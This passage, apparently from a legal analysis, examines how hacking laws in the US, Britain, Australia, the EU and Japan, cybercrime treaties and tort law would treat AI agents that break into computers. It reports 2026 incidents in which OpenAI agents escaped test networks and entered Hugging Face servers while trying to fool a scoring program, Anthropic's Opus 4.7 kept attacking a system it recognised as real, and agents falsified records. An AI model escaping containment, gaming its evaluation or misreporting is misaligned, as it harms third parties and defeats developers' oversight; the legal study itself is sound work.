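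Intent is also easier to prove once the developer knows that the agent has entered another company's server. If the engineers see this in their logs and decide to leave the agent running, they can no longer claim they thought the network was sealed. A prosecutor would therefore want to know what the developer did in the hours after the discovery.

The law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another, so someone who shoots at one person and kills a bystander is still guilty of murder. But the engineers had no criminal intent to transfer, because they meant the agent to attack their own dummy machines, which they had every right to do.

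Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document the risks and precautions before reducing a model's safeguards, because such a record can be a defence to recklessness. The record can also be evidence for the prosecution. If a memo identifies an open route to the internet and the company runs the test anyway, the memo would prove that the company knew of the risk.

### People who cause an offence, and their employers

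A separate federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2, covers people who commit crimes through others. Anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is as guilty as if they had done it themselves, provided the act would be an offence if they or another person performed it directly. Whoever performs the act need not be guilty of anything, so the statute fits someone who acts through an AI agent. It also fits the stranger in the delegated task, who acts through the assistants of people who know nothing about it, but not the engineers in the test escape, because they did not wilfully cause a break-in.

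The same statute punishes people who help with a crime only if they intend to help it succeed. A company that publishes an open-weight model may know that some of the model's many users will misuse it, but that knowledge alone isn't an intention to help one particular user hold a hospital's files for ransom.

Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), federal courts have held corporations criminally responsible for crimes their employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. If an OpenAI engineer had knowingly sent an agent into Hugging Face to improve a test result, prosecutors could have charged both the engineer and OpenAI. An AI agent is not an employee under this rule, even if it does an employee's work.

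The case is harder when several employees each know part of what happened. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to combine different employees' knowledge when deciding whether a bank had wilfully failed to report large cash withdrawals. Prosecutors could try to combine the knowledge of the OpenAI staff who saw agents online in May with that of the staff who responded to the alert in June. This could show that the company knew its agents had escaped before, but not that anybody meant them to enter Hugging Face. Courts are much more reluctant to piece together an intention that no single employee had.

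### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security. Cohen and colleagues report that its fourth section directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. The section specifically mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully and then use that data for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

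The order may make prosecutors more willing to investigate and bring charges, but it can't change the elements of an offence that Congress wrote. The words "illegally" and "unlawfully" apply only where somebody has already broken the law. Cohen and colleagues go too far when they suggest that companies may now face criminal and civil exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. A company that lacked the required intention on 1 June would still have lacked it on 3 June, and the order gives private plaintiffs no new claim.

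### The four fact patterns

The results below assume the facts as stated and cover only the CFAA.

| Fact pattern | Who accesses the computers | Is the access or damage intentional? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | The man who instructed the agent | Yes, both | Guilty of (a)(5)(A) and extortion |
| Test escape | Probably the developer | No, until someone discovers the break-in and lets it continue | Responsibility gap |
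| Delegated task, with an outsider | The stranger or the assistants' users, which is unsettled | Yes for the stranger, no for the users | The stranger is guilty, probably of (a)(5)(A), and the users are not |
| Delegated task, no outsider | Probably the user | No | Responsibility gap |
| Ownerless spread | Whoever released the first copy, or possibly nobody after that | Unknown, because nobody can identify that person | Proof gap, or a responsibility gap if the release was an accident |

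In the deliberate release, the ransom demand adds an offence under section 1030(a)(7), which covers demanding money in connection with damage done to a computer to facilitate the extortion. In the delegated task, it may be unclear who accessed the assistants, but the stranger knowingly transmitted an instruction meant to alter their settings. A court would probably treat that alteration as damage, because it impairs the integrity of the assistants' software. The stranger's later use of the passwords would be a separate offence of unauthorised access.

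The legal gap in the test escape is specific to AI only if a human contractor in the agent's place would have realised that he had left the exercise. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 comes close to that case, because it recognised that a system was real and continued, while Anthropic's staff did not know what it had recognised.

### Would a prosecution succeed?

Describing the existing statute as a law written for human intruders understates the case for using it. An American jury convicted the author of a self-spreading program when the statute was a few years old, and Congress has since added offences that cover more conduct. Juries can infer intention from circumstances, including repeated warnings and a task that consists of breaking into computers. When agents only copy information, a prosecutor can use (a)(2), which does not require proof of damage.

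The argument that a prosecution would fail rests on the statute's text and on how judges have recently read it. Ropes & Gray places *Amazon v. Perplexity* in a line of cases, including *Van Buren*, in which courts refused to extend an existing statute beyond its core purpose. Breaking into Hugging Face is much closer to that purpose than shopping on Amazon is. But the rule of lenity would favour a developer if a prosecutor asked a court to treat recklessness about an escape as intentional access. The statute's separate recklessness offence makes the prosecutor's argument harder still, because Congress used "intentionally" for the access and "recklessly" for the damage in the same sentence.

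The sceptics have the better argument about the test escape, on the facts known so far, but a weak one about the deliberate release. The evidence for a gap, however, consists of a reading of the statute and a dispute among lawyers. No judge has yet ruled on what "intentionally accesses" means when an agent escapes from a test.

### A worm that costs 40,000 owners $60 each

A worm can cause a large total loss even when each victim loses little. Suppose an agent infects 40,000 home computers and each owner pays a technician $60 to remove it. The total loss is $2.4 million, well above the $5,000 threshold that raises the maximum sentence for reckless damage from one year in prison to five.

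The government can count nearly all of the losses. In a case brought by the United States, the CFAA lets prosecutors add up losses across computers if they result from "a related course of conduct" within one year. The losses of just 84 of the 40,000 owners, which total $5,040, would be enough. Prosecutors could instead prove damage to ten computers within a year. Either way, they would still have to prove that the defendant intended the access or the damage.

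The owners would have a much harder time suing under the CFAA. Section 1030(g) allows anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation to sue, but the violation must involve one of the listed harms, and damage to ten computers doesn't count for this purpose. An owner with a $60 bill is far below the $5,000 loss threshold. Only the government may add losses from related conduct affecting other computers, which seems to prevent the owners from combining theirs to reach it.

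The owners could respond that the threshold refers to loss to "1 or more persons", that some trial courts have let groups of plaintiffs combine losses from a single act, and that releasing the worm was one act. The defendant would answer that an adaptive agent broke into each computer separately, often by a different method, and that combining the losses would make the special rule for the government almost pointless. The defendant's reading fits the text better, so the owners may well lack a remedy under the statute even if everybody knows who released the worm.

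The other listed harms let some victims sue without proving $5,000 of loss, such as a hospital whose patients' treatment was disrupted or a person who was physically injured. Hugging Face would probably meet the threshold after a break-in that reached 41 production servers, because "loss" includes the reasonable cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion. Plaintiffs must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. Those who rely only on the $5,000 threshold can recover only economic losses.

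Every plaintiff still has to prove a violation, including the required intent. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims might sue on theories of "recklessness or foreseeability", but a foreseeable break-in that nobody intended does not violate the CFAA. Section 1030(g) also bars suits under it for the "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware, software or firmware, which would probably defeat a claim that a developer built its agent or sandbox badly. A victim might try to avoid the bar by arguing that a misconfigured gateway was careless operation rather than careless design, but would still have to prove an intentional violation. The bar applies only to claims under section 1030(g), so victims can still bring negligence claims under state law.

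## Testing hacking laws in other countries and the cybercrime treaties

The American statute doesn't cover the engineers in the test escape, because they never intended their agent to enter anyone else's computer. Other countries define their offences differently, so a prosecutor in London, Canberra or Tokyo might have a stronger case on the same facts. The result depends largely on whether someone who causes an act counts as doing it, what recklessness covers and whether making the tool is itself a crime. It can also depend on the rules for deciding what a company knew and for dealing with conduct abroad. None of the laws below makes it a crime merely to be careless about where an agent might go. Australia's rules on companies come closest, though they would help a prosecutor more against the employer than against the engineers.

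### Causing a break-in without typing a command

British law largely avoids the American question of who "accesses" a computer when an agent does the work. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence if he causes a computer to perform any function, intends thereby to secure access to a program or data, and knows that this access is unauthorised. That computer can be his own, according to *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors. The man in the deliberate release is therefore guilty as soon as he starts his agent, before it has broken into anything. He is guilty even though the agent picks the targets, because his intention need not concern any particular computer.

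Section 3 covers a person who does an unauthorised act intending to impair a computer or its data, or reckless about whether it will. The offence carries up to ten years in prison. Doing an act includes causing one, and an "act" can be a series of acts. These definitions fit the stranger in the delegated task, who posts one message and leaves other people's assistants to alter their own settings and pass the instruction on. He can't easily claim that the owners consented by letting their assistants receive messages, since the High Court rejected a similar argument in Lennon's case.

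For the worst cases, Parliament added section 3ZA in 2015. It applies when an unauthorised act causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption of health services, and the act need not be the only or main cause of the damage. Someone who tells an agent to encrypt every computer it can reach could face 14 years in prison for the risk to hospitals alone, or life if they create a significant risk of serious illness, injury or death.

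All these offences require the defendant to know, at the time, that the access or act is unauthorised. The engineers in the test escape intended to secure access only to their own dummy machines, so section 1 does not apply. They may have caused the agent's later acts on a stranger's server, but they didn't know about those acts. Under sections 3 and 3ZA, recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the lack of authorisation. The American reckless damage offence has a similar structure, but the British Act leaves less room for argument because it states the knowledge requirement explicitly.

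Part 10.7 of Australia's Criminal Code has an even broader rule on causation. A person causes unauthorised access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, which could easily describe launching an agent on a poorly isolated network. But the basic access offence, section 478.1, requires the person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised. It also covers only restricted data, meaning data behind an access control system. The more serious offence of modifying data, section 477.2, accepts recklessness about the resulting impairment but still requires knowledge that the modification is unauthorised.

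The European Union's Directive 2013/40 sets minimum standards for national criminal laws on attacks against information systems, and prosecutors charge people under those laws. The Directive requires member states to punish intentional access without right where the intruder infringes a security measure. According to its preamble, it does not impose criminal liability on someone who doesn't know that access was unauthorised, which describes the engineers' situation almost exactly.

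The security-measure condition causes a different problem in the delegated task, because a message in a group chat may not infringe any security measure. The stranger would probably still be guilty of interfering with data, a separate offence without that condition, because his instruction alters the assistants' settings.

### A wider meaning of intention

The meaning of "intentionally" varies between countries. German and Japanese courts generally treat conditional intent as sufficient, which means that a person recognises that a result may well happen and accepts it. An American prosecutor who relies on foresight usually has to show that the defendant knew the result was practically certain. The drafters of the Budapest Convention, the main cybercrime treaty, left the exact meaning to each country.

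This could matter a great deal after a test escape. Suppose an engineer writes to a colleague that the agents will probably get out again and attack somebody, but that the results are worth it. In Germany, that message would be strong evidence of intent, even if he thought an attack was far from certain. If he had written instead that the new barrier ought to hold, he would probably have been only careless, because he trusted that the break-in would not happen. On the published record, OpenAI's staff were closer to the second case, because OpenAI made repairs before its July tests.

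British courts treat a person who deliberately avoids finding out the truth as if he knew it, so a manager who suspects that agents are outside the network can't protect himself by refusing to read the logs. This rule helps prosecutors more with a cover-up than with an honest mistake. It also doesn't let them use what the agent worked out as proof of what the defendant knew. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised that one of its targets was real, but under the British Act, the test is what "he", the person charged, knew.

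### Leaving the agent running

Once the developer discovers the break-in, a British prosecutor has a much better case. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and went to sleep in another room. The House of Lords upheld his arson conviction. He had started the fire by accident, but once he knew about it, he had a duty to take reasonable steps to limit the damage.

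The comparison with an escaped agent is close, because engineers who find their agent inside another company's server have created a danger by accident and can usually end it by stopping a program on their own computers. If they leave it running to see what it does next, a court could treat their inaction as part of the offence. The defence would reply that the Computer Misuse Act punishes acts, and that Parliament said nothing about failing to stop one. That argument is weaker under section 3, where an act can be a series of acts, because the agent is still carrying out the series that the engineers started.

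*Miller* might even apply to an agent that is released by accident and becomes ownerless. The squatter could have met his duty by calling for help instead of putting the fire out himself. Similarly, someone who can't recall an agent could still warn the authorities and hand over its code. No court has applied the case to escaped software, and a prosecutor would still need to identify the person and prove what he knew.

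### Making and supplying the tool

A law against making or supplying hacking tools can apply to people who never break into a computer. Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* punishes anyone who makes, adapts or supplies an "article" intending it to be used in a computer offence. An article includes any program or electronic data, so it can cover a model's weights, a worm's harness and possibly the text of a malicious prompt.

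Section 3A goes further for suppliers, who are liable if they believe the article is likely to be used in an offence. A company that publishes an open-weight model might be liable, particularly if it predicts in its own safety report that criminals will use the model to break into computers. American law on helping with a crime would require the company to intend to help the crime succeed.

The company could reasonably argue that millions of people may download the model for lawful purposes, so the chance that any one copy will be used in a crime is small. If the court considered all the copies together, some misuse would be nearly certain, but the same is true of a popular programming language. British courts have not settled which approach applies to AI models. A judge would probably hesitate to criminalize publishing general-purpose software. It would be much easier to make the case against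 someone who strips out a model's safeguards and offers it to ransomware gangs.

Most other laws are narrower. The European Directive applies only if the person intends the tool to be used for an offence, and it covers only programs "designed or adapted primarily" for that purpose, along with passwords and similar data. An ordinary language model is not designed primarily for hacking, but a worm built around one would be. Australia makes it a crime to produce or supply data intending that someone use it in a computer offence.

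Japan has gone furthest in making malicious code an offence in its own right. Since 2011, Article 168-2 of its Penal Code has punished anyone who, without good reason, creates or supplies a program whose improper commands make a computer act against its user's intentions. The person must intend the program to run on somebody else's computer, but it need not have infected anything. The maximum penalty is three years in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen. Another article punishes possession for the same purpose.

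Two Japanese cases show the range of the offence. In October 2024, the Tokyo District Court gave a suspended sentence to a man whose offences included using generative AI to make a malicious program. In January 2022, the Supreme Court acquitted a website operator whose page used visitors' processors to mine cryptocurrency without telling them. The court held that the program acted against the users' intentions but was not improper, partly because its effect on their computers was slight. An agent that takes over a graphics processor and attacks other machines from it would be much harder to defend.

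The Japanese offence suits the deliberate release well because the police could act before the worm spreads. It doesn't cover the test escape, where nobody forms a criminal purpose, since the engineers meant their agent to run on their own machines and attack only those. A tool offence generally works better the earlier someone forms such a purpose.

### What a company knows

English courts have traditionally attributed a crime to a company only if someone senior enough to be its "directing mind and will" had the required state of mind. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a shop manager was not senior enough. Parliament relaxed the rule in 2023, making a company liable when a senior manager acting within their authority commits one of a list of economic crimes, which did not include computer misuse. In 2025 the government introduced the Crime and Policing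 Bill, which included a proposal to extend the relaxed rule to all offences.

Even an extended version of the English rule would require one senior manager to be personally guilty. Under either version, the knowledge of the OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board would count as the company's only if a senior manager shared it.

Under section 12.3 of Australia's Criminal Code, a prosecutor may not need to find a guilty manager to prove that a company had the required intention, knowledge or recklessness. It is enough that the company expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. A prosecutor can prove this by showing that a corporate culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach of the law, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Culture includes policies and practices, and it can be the culture of the department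 where the events took place.

The break-in at the Medicare portal in June 2026 would be a good test of this rule. An Australian prosecutor would first have to show that the agents reached restricted data. California's allegation that the data was "non-public" doesn't settle this, because an unpublished file may have no access control. She would then argue that OpenAI's employees substantially contributed to the access by running the agents. To prove the state of mind, she could rely on the escape of 26 May and look for evidence that the teams involved had come to tolerate agents going online without permission.

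OpenAI could answer that its sandboxes and repairs were evidence of a culture that required compliance. It could also raise the harder legal objection that section 12.3 refers to a company that permitted "the commission of the offence", and if no human had the necessary intention or knowledge, there was arguably no offence to permit. The prosecutor's reading is at least as good, since a rule about culture would add little if it always required a guilty individual. But prosecutors have rarely used these provisions, so there is little case law to settle the point.

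In June 2026, the maximum fine for a company under section 478.1 was about A$200,000 for each offence, which would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. A conviction would matter more as a ruling on whether a company can be guilty of an intrusion that none of its staff intended.

Japan's Penal Code, at the other extreme, does not punish companies. A company can be guilty only where a particular statute provides for it, so a prosecutor using the Code's malicious-program offence has to find a guilty individual.

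### The Budapest Convention and the unsupervised agent

The Budapest Convention of 2001 is the main reason hacking laws around the world look alike. It obliges the countries that join to create certain offences, rather than punishing anyone directly. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June 2026, including the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan.

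The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) requires countries to punish illegal access, interception, interference with data or systems, and misuse of hacking tools, when committed intentionally. The tool offence also requires intent that the tool be used in a crime. It exempts authorised testing, so it does not cover a developer testing its own agent on its own machines.

Article 12 makes companies liable in two situations. In the first, a person with a leading position commits an offence for the company's benefit. In the second, a leading person's "lack of supervision or control" makes an offence possible. A test escape could involve such a lapse, but the offence must also be committed for the company's benefit by "a natural person acting under its authority".

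Suppose a junior security tester at an AI company breaks into a competitor's server to improve the company's results, and his manager never checks what he does. The company is liable under Article 12. If the manager instead fails to supervise an AI agent that does the same thing, the company may not be liable, because an agent is not a natural person. Under the human comparison, this gap is specific to AI, since the company would have been liable if it had given the work to a person.

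A prosecutor could try to treat the agent as a tool and the engineer who launched it as the natural person who committed the offence, but the offence requires intent, and the engineer did not intend the break-in. The prosecutor could instead treat the agent as the subordinate who committed the offence. The agent did enter the server deliberately, but it is not a natural person.

The offence may also not meet the condition that it benefit the company. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool OpenAI's own scoring program, which was hardly in the company's interest. A prosecutor might argue that the company benefits from testing its models as cheaply and quickly as possible, but that benefit comes from the test, and the treaty requires a benefit from the offence.

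The European Directive is slightly wider because it covers poor supervision of "a person under its authority", without the word "natural". A court might therefore include a subsidiary or a contractor's company, but software is still not a person, and somebody must still have committed an offence.

Countries can still do more, because the treaty sets only a minimum. The liability it requires can be criminal, civil or administrative. Its parties also publish guidance notes on how it applies to newer threats, including botnets, ransomware and new forms of malware. In a note on AI agents, they could say that countries should treat a person who launches an agent as accessing whatever it enters. They could not plausibly interpret "natural person" to include an agent, so a duty to supervise agents would have to come from national law or a change to the treaty.

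### The United Nations convention

The United Nations adopted a second treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. Its text, in the European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), largely repeats the Budapest offences. Illegal access, interference and misuse of tools are again crimes only if intentional. Countries may also criminalise preparing for an offence, which might cover someone who builds a worm but has not yet released it. Where appropriate, they must set a long limitation period for prosecution, and extend or suspend it if the suspect has evaded justice. This could help if an agent spreads without an owner and investigators identify the person originally responsible years later.

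Article 18 is more general about companies. It requires countries to make them liable for "participation in the offences", in line with each country's legal principles. It omits Budapest's supervision rule and the phrase about a natural person acting under the company's authority. A country could therefore hold companies liable for badly supervised agents consistently with the article, but it is not obliged to. "Participation" also requires an offence to participate in, so the lack of intention is again a problem.

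The treaty is not yet in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reported on 4 December that 96 countries had signed it and three of the required 40 had ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists those three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and the last day for signing is 31 December 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. Britain, Australia, China and the European Union signed on the first day, and the Dutch Treaty Database shows that India, Norway and the Netherlands followed in September 2026. The United States has not signed.

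Early ratifications also show how much the offences can vary. Azerbaijan will punish illegal access only if the intruder breaches security measures and intends to obtain data or has some other dishonest or criminal intent. It will punish interference with data only if it causes serious harm. The treaty allows both limits. An agent that quietly copies itself onto an Azerbaijani server and changes little else might therefore not commit the offence of interfering with data, although the same copying would clearly involve an offence in Britain. Vietnam has declared that companies will be criminally liable only where its own Criminal Code already provides for it.

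A meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol. Propp sees it as another opening for Russia, which first proposed the treaty, to promote state control of information. Governments that want a rule on AI agents could raise it there, but they would have to accept that other proposals will be discussed too.

### Reaching a defendant abroad

On paper, location is a smaller obstacle than the mental element. The British offences in sections 1 and 3 apply if either the defendant or the target computer is in the relevant part of the United Kingdom. Section 3ZA applies even if only the serious damage, or a significant risk of it, is there. If an agent running in California breaks into a London hospital's computers, a British court can try whoever is responsible. British citizens can also commit these offences from abroad if the conduct is a crime where they are.

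The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies more narrowly abroad when the offence involves hacking tools, which section 3A covers. The only link to Britain that the Act defines for section 3A offences committed abroad is British nationality, which applies to individuals but not companies. Section 3A therefore probably doesn't apply to a foreign company that publishes a dangerous model from its own country, unless a court decides that the company supplies the model in Britain whenever someone there downloads it.

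Australia's computer offences apply to conduct that has results in Australia, and to Australian citizens and companies wherever they act. If a foreign company acted wholly abroad, the attorney-general has to consent to the prosecution, so the government can weigh the diplomatic consequences of charging, for example, an American AI company. The European Directive requires each member state to cover attacks on systems in its territory, even if the attacker is elsewhere, and attacks by its own nationals.

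If an agent spreads without an owner, dozens of courts might have jurisdiction over whoever released the first copy, but this helps only if investigators can find that person. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, which the cybercrime treaties make more likely.

### Which differences matter

The table compares the rules as they would apply to an AI agent. "Permission" means the defendant's knowledge that he lacked it.

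| Law | Does causing an act count? | Is recklessness enough? | Making or supplying tools | Company liability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Computer Misuse Act | Yes | For damage, but not for permission | Offence, and suppliers need only believe misuse is likely | Needs a guilty senior person | Computers in the UK, and British individuals abroad |
| Australian Criminal Code, Part 10.7 | Yes, if the conduct substantially contributes | For impairment, but not for permission | Offence if intended for a computer crime | Corporate culture may supply the mental element | Results in Australia, and Australians anywhere |
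| EU Directive 2013/40 | National law decides | Not required | Offence if intended, for programs made primarily for hacking | Leading person, or poor supervision of a person | Systems in the member state, and its nationals |
| Japan's Penal Code, article 168-2 | Covers making, supplying and releasing the program | No | Offence if meant to run on another person's computer | None | Mainly offences at least partly in Japan |
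| Budapest Convention | National law decides | Not required | Offence if intended, for programs made primarily for hacking | Leading person, or poor supervision of a natural person | Territory, and usually nationals |
| UN Convention | National law decides | Not required | Similar to Budapest | "Participation", as national law defines it | Territory, with nationals and victims optional |

Conditional intent and Australia's culture rule do the most to narrow the responsibility gap in the test escape. Conditional intent can apply to a developer that foresaw another escape and accepted it, and the culture rule can apply to a company whose managers each knew too little. Both require evidence from inside the company. Neither would support convicting a developer that took reasonable care but was wrong about one gateway, and many people would say the criminal law should not punish such a developer.

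Broad causation rules make it clear who broke in, which is an advantage over the American statute. They are still less useful than they look, because the engineers escape liability under the knowledge requirement. That requirement also protects the user in the delegated task where no outsider is involved. There is less reason to aim a new offence at her than at the developer, since she has less control over how the assistant behaves.

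Someone who deliberately releases a worm would be guilty under existing law in Britain, Australia, Japan and any EU country that has properly implemented the Directive. The stranger in the delegated task would probably be guilty in most of these countries too, though a Japanese court might have to decide whether a malicious instruction in ordinary language counts as an improper command to a computer.

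None of these readings of statutes would be as useful as an Australian ruling on whether a company's culture can establish an intention that no employee had, or a German judgment on a developer who expected an AI agent to escape and carried on.

### Reform in Britain

British reform mostly addresses other problems. The Cybercrime Risk Orders and search powers planned for the National Security Bill might help the police restrain a known hacker or find evidence against him. They would not make a developer guilty of a break-in it did not know about.

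Parliament would need to draft any new defence for good-faith security researchers carefully, because AI developers also run their agents' hacking exercises as security research. A broad defence might protect engineers who discover that their agent has entered a stranger's server and let it continue. The defence could exclude anyone who knows that an agent has left the agreed test and fails to stop it.

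## Testing who pays: negligence, strict liability and product liability

Victims have a better chance of winning a civil case than prosecutors have of winning a criminal one, because several kinds of civil claim don't require anyone to have intended a break-in. A civil claim under the CFAA does require that intent, so most American victims of a test escape would have to rely on tort law, the state law of civil wrongs. Tort law compensates some losses much more readily than others, so a developer could owe an injured patient full compensation and a business nothing, even if the same agent harmed both.

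### One outbreak and three victims

Suppose an agent leaves a developer's test network and copies itself onto machines at a hospital, a web-hosting company and several thousand homes. The developer has plenty of money and had received warnings that its agents were reaching the internet.

The hospital's scanners stop working, and doctors treat a stroke patient four hours late. She survives with a permanent disability, and her medical bills, lost earnings and suffering come to $500,000. An online retailer loses $2 million of revenue because the hosting company's servers are down for four days, though the agent never enters a computer the retailer owns. A home user loses the files on her computer, including family photographs, and pays $1,500 to recover some of them.

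The retailer's claim is smaller than its lost revenue, because courts compensate only lost profit. If the retailer saved $1.2 million by not buying and shipping goods, its loss is $800,000.

### Negligence

A victim who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, acted carelessly, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. It covers a company's internal tests as well as the products it sells, because anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care.

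American judges often decide what was reasonable with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. If a second barrier around the test network costs $100,000 and would prevent a 5 per cent chance of a $10 million loss, P × L is $500,000. That is more than the barrier costs, so the developer should have built it. Nobody can measure P this precisely for an escaping agent, but an earlier escape raises any sensible estimate of P without making the barrier more expensive. Ignoring that warning therefore badly weakens the developer's defence in court.

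The patient would not have to explain why the model attacked a hospital. As Ramakrishnan points out, courts judge employers by how they train and supervise their staff, without explaining how a human brain works. They could similarly judge a developer by its network design, its monitoring and its response to alerts. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from the agent's behaviour alone when that behaviour closely resembles a crime. This would help victims who can't afford experts to review the developer's records.

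Causation could be harder to prove. If the developer carelessly skipped a network check, but the agent escaped through a flaw the check would not have found, the carelessness did not cause the injury. According to Ramakrishnan, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the opacity of AI models will make this link difficult to establish. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the standard of proof when carelessness makes a particular kind of accident more likely and that accident then happens, as a federal appeals court did in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). His reply is convincing for a test escape, since poor isolation is careless because agents may get out.

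A free and deliberate act by another person sometimes breaks the chain of causation, but an AI agent's choices probably do not. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that a leading summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) reports that California now generally bars companies that develop, modify or use AI from avoiding liability solely because the AI acted autonomously, though they can still argue that they took reasonable care.

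A criminal's intervention doesn't always protect a careless defendant either. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's Supreme Court recognised a duty to guard anthrax against theft by someone who might use it to kill. A developer that stores a dangerous model's weights carelessly could owe a similar duty. Courts are more lenient about ordinary sales. They have held, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether a buyer has a driving licence.

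The retailer would probably get nothing from the developer, because its loss is purely financial. Negligence law generally compensates lost income only if it follows from an injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes. A single accident can cause financial losses to so many people that judges are reluctant to make the defendant pay them all. The retailer would also get nothing from a builder who carelessly cut the hosting company's power cable, so this gap isn't specific to AI.

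The householder's claim depends on whether a court treats destroyed files as damaged property, and American courts have disagreed about that. Since no lawyer would take a $1,500 case on its own, she would probably need to join a class action.

A company whose servers an agent enters may also have only financial losses, such as the cost of investigating the break-in. Ramakrishnan calls this type of problem a "remedial black hole". He proposes a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person took them. Hacking clearly qualifies, though courts would have to extend the duty to agents that escape before release. The proposal would help the hosting company more than the retailer, whose computers the agent did not enter.

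### Foreseeability after the 2026 incidents

A defendant isn't negligent for failing to prevent something that no reasonable person would have expected. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warned that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent but later defendants could not. He said that proving somebody could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

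Calo is right about later defendants, but OpenAI's position is weaker than his remark implies, because its August report shows that agents had already reached the internet in May. Other developers can hardly claim the problem is unique to OpenAI, because the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that Google has also revealed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during testing in May.

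Courts judge foreseeability by what a reasonable defendant would have known at the time. A developer that ran a badly isolated test in September 2026 could no longer say, as it could have in April, that no laboratory had disclosed such a break-in. Earlier incidents, ignored warnings and disabled safety controls matter even more in a negligence claim than they do for criminal intent. Writing about criminal intent on 30 July, Alston & Bird cautioned that such facts could change their analysis of an unanticipated hack.

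The victim usually has to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, but not its exact route or full extent. An adaptive agent's choice of a method nobody predicted therefore matters less than it does in criminal law. A court can relax the requirement further by describing the harm broadly. "An agent breaks into outside computers" was plainly foreseeable by August 2026, but "an agent copies itself through a hosting company and delays a stroke patient's scan" might not have been. A broad description is fair to a developer testing hacking agents. It would be much harsher on the shop owner in the delegated task, since there is little evidence in the public record that an ordinary user should expect her assistant to attack anyone.

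Ramakrishnan warns that liability also gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks. For example, a lawyer worried about damages might have advised Anthropic against the search of its records that uncovered its break-ins.

No American court has yet tested these arguments in a victim's claim for compensation after an agent's escape. Hugging Face's chief executive said on 31 July that the company would not sue for now. Dickinson Wright describes two suits. A non-profit organisation filed one under California's computer-access and unfair competition statutes, and Florida's attorney general filed the other, asking a court to restrict OpenAI's development of new models.

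### Why an agent is not an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer is usually liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took every care. Weil wrote that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times. But the rule requires somebody to have committed a tort, and software cannot commit one because it is not a legal person.

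Compared with the treatment of human employees, this gap is specific to AI, because a developer avoids liability for an agent that it might have had for a person doing the same job. The gap is narrower than it first appears, since an employee who hacked a stranger's server only to cheat on a test might be acting outside his job, and his employer might then not be liable either.

Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, 2024) think courts could plausibly extend vicarious liability to AI agents, but Ramakrishnan sees serious conceptual difficulties with this. For example, a court would need a standard for calling an agent careless, and it isn't obvious whether that should be a reasonable person or a reasonable AI system.

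A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes treating whatever an AI does as the act of the company that deployed it. If liability depended on intent, the court would look for that intent in the AI. Anthropic would then be held responsible for what Opus 4.7 recognised about its target. The rule is simple and would close much of the gap, but a company's liability would depend partly on records that agents sometimes falsify.

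### Dynamite, tigers and Weil's proposal

Someone who blasts with dynamite must pay for the damage even if he took reasonable precautions, and so must the owner of a pet tiger that bites a neighbour. American courts impose this strict liability on activities that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when done carefully. Weil uses both examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* to argue for similar liability in frontier AI development.

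Weil's own summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, suggests that courts could put the training and deployment of unpredictable, uncontrollable AI systems in this category. State legislatures could also instruct them to do so. The patient would then have to prove only that the agent injured her and that the harm resulted from the danger that made the activity abnormal. She would not have to prove that the developer's test network was carelessly built.

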